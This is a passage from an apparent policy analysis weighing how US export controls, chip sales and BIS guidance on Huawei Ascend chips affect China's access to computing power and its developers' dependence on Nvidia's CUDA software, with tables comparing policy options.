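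| DeepSeek published Ascend kernels after Beijing offered it some H200s | Fits, because the offer was small | Expected |
| Huawei and DeepSeek work together on chips | Fits | Fits |

Huang's explanation largely fits Chinese companies, which buy or rent Nvidia chips whenever they can and port their software when they can't. Kuiken's explanation better fits Beijing, which since 2025 has decided how many Nvidia chips may enter the mainland. A US decision to allow sales therefore preserves the lock-in only to the extent that Beijing lets companies buy the chips.

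Supporters of sales can argue that Beijing became so determined because of the earlier US controls. That is plausible, but no evidence can settle it because nobody can observe a China that never faced controls. In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia could sell the H800 with little interference from Beijing, and China's developers stayed on CUDA. But Ascend was a much weaker alternative then, so the same policy might not have the same result today.

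Keeping developers on CUDA also takes better chips than it used to. According to Morgan Stanley figures cited in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*, the Ascend 950 produces 50 to 150% more tokens per second than the H20. A Chinese company with code for both chips now has little reason to choose the H20, so Washington would have to allow sales of the H200 or something better to preserve the lock-in. Each time Huawei improves its chips, preserving it means letting China buy more computing power.

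Developers who leave CUDA don't necessarily move to CANN. Morgan Stanley expected Huawei to have 62% of the Chinese market in 2026, Cambricon 14%, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5% each. The Next Web points out that each maker's chips have their own software, so no Chinese company gets the lock-in that CUDA gave Nvidia. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and the code written for those chips may be of little use on Ascend. Dividing porting work among several software platforms makes it less useful to other developers, although languages such as TileLang can partly offset this.

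### Discouraging the use of Ascend abroad

The US can also try to keep developers on CUDA by making Ascend riskier to use. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world may break US export rules, The Decoder reports. The guidance named the 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that Huawei had designed the chips with US technology, or that their manufacturer had used equipment that depends on US software.

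The guidance has had little visible effect in China, where DeepSeek and China Telecom use Ascend openly. It is more of a threat to a bank or cloud company outside China that needs American chips, software or customers. Such a company might stay with Nvidia even if Ascend were cheaper. Unlike selling chips to China, keeping these companies on Nvidia supports CUDA without giving China any computing power.

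Ascend has barely been tested abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The US guidance was a week old and may have contributed to the withdrawal, but limited supply is a simpler explanation for Huawei's small presence abroad. Huawei can't meet demand at home, and 3,000 chips would be only 0.2% of its estimated output for 2026.

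That could change if Huawei's production grows. Huang fears that buyers in the Middle East will choose Chinese chips to run Chinese models, which can happen only if Huawei has chips to export. The November 2026 rule may also help Huawei sell in South-East Asia, because non-American companies there now need a US licence for Nvidia's best chips. A Malaysian company has to wait longer for those chips, though buying Huawei's instead carries a legal risk.

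### What can last and what can't

Arguments about whether the controls are working often mix up three things. Access denial lasts as long as Chinese developers can't buy, rent or smuggle Nvidia's best chips. The compute gap lasts as long as China has much less computing power than the US. Software dependence lasts as long as leaving CUDA is harder than staying with it. A policy can strengthen one of these while weakening another.

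| Policy | Access denial | Compute gap | Dependence on CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell H200s, if Beijing lets companies buy them | Ends for that chip | Narrows | Probably lasts longer |
| Ban sales but allow rental abroad | Mostly nominal | Narrows while rental continues | Lasts, especially in training |
| Ban sales and large-scale rental | Strong, if enforced | Widens at first | Weakens fastest |
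| Restrict memory and chip-making equipment | Doesn't apply | Lasts longest | Lasts longer, because Ascend stays scarce |
| Warn against using Ascend | Doesn't apply | Little effect | Lasts longer outside China |

Access denial has been the least durable so far. Chinese companies got around the first rule for a year by buying the H800, and the second for about three years by renting chips overseas. Smugglers have also brought enough Nvidia hardware, including Blackwell chips, into China to build several large clusters, though the Journal's sources said this fell far short of the demand for training.

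The compute gap depends much more on manufacturing than on software lock-in. If DeepSeek trains V5 entirely on Ascend, it will show that one laboratory can do without CUDA, but Huawei's total output will still be far behind Nvidia's. Conversely, large H200 sales could keep most Chinese developers on CUDA while narrowing the gap.

Dependence on Nvidia's software gives the US leverage, but using that leverage weakens it. A laboratory whose training code runs only on Nvidia chips has a serious problem if Washington cuts off its rented cluster, and the November rule may cause several such problems by February 2027. The laboratories that recover will have code that runs on other hardware, so the next cut-off will hurt them less.
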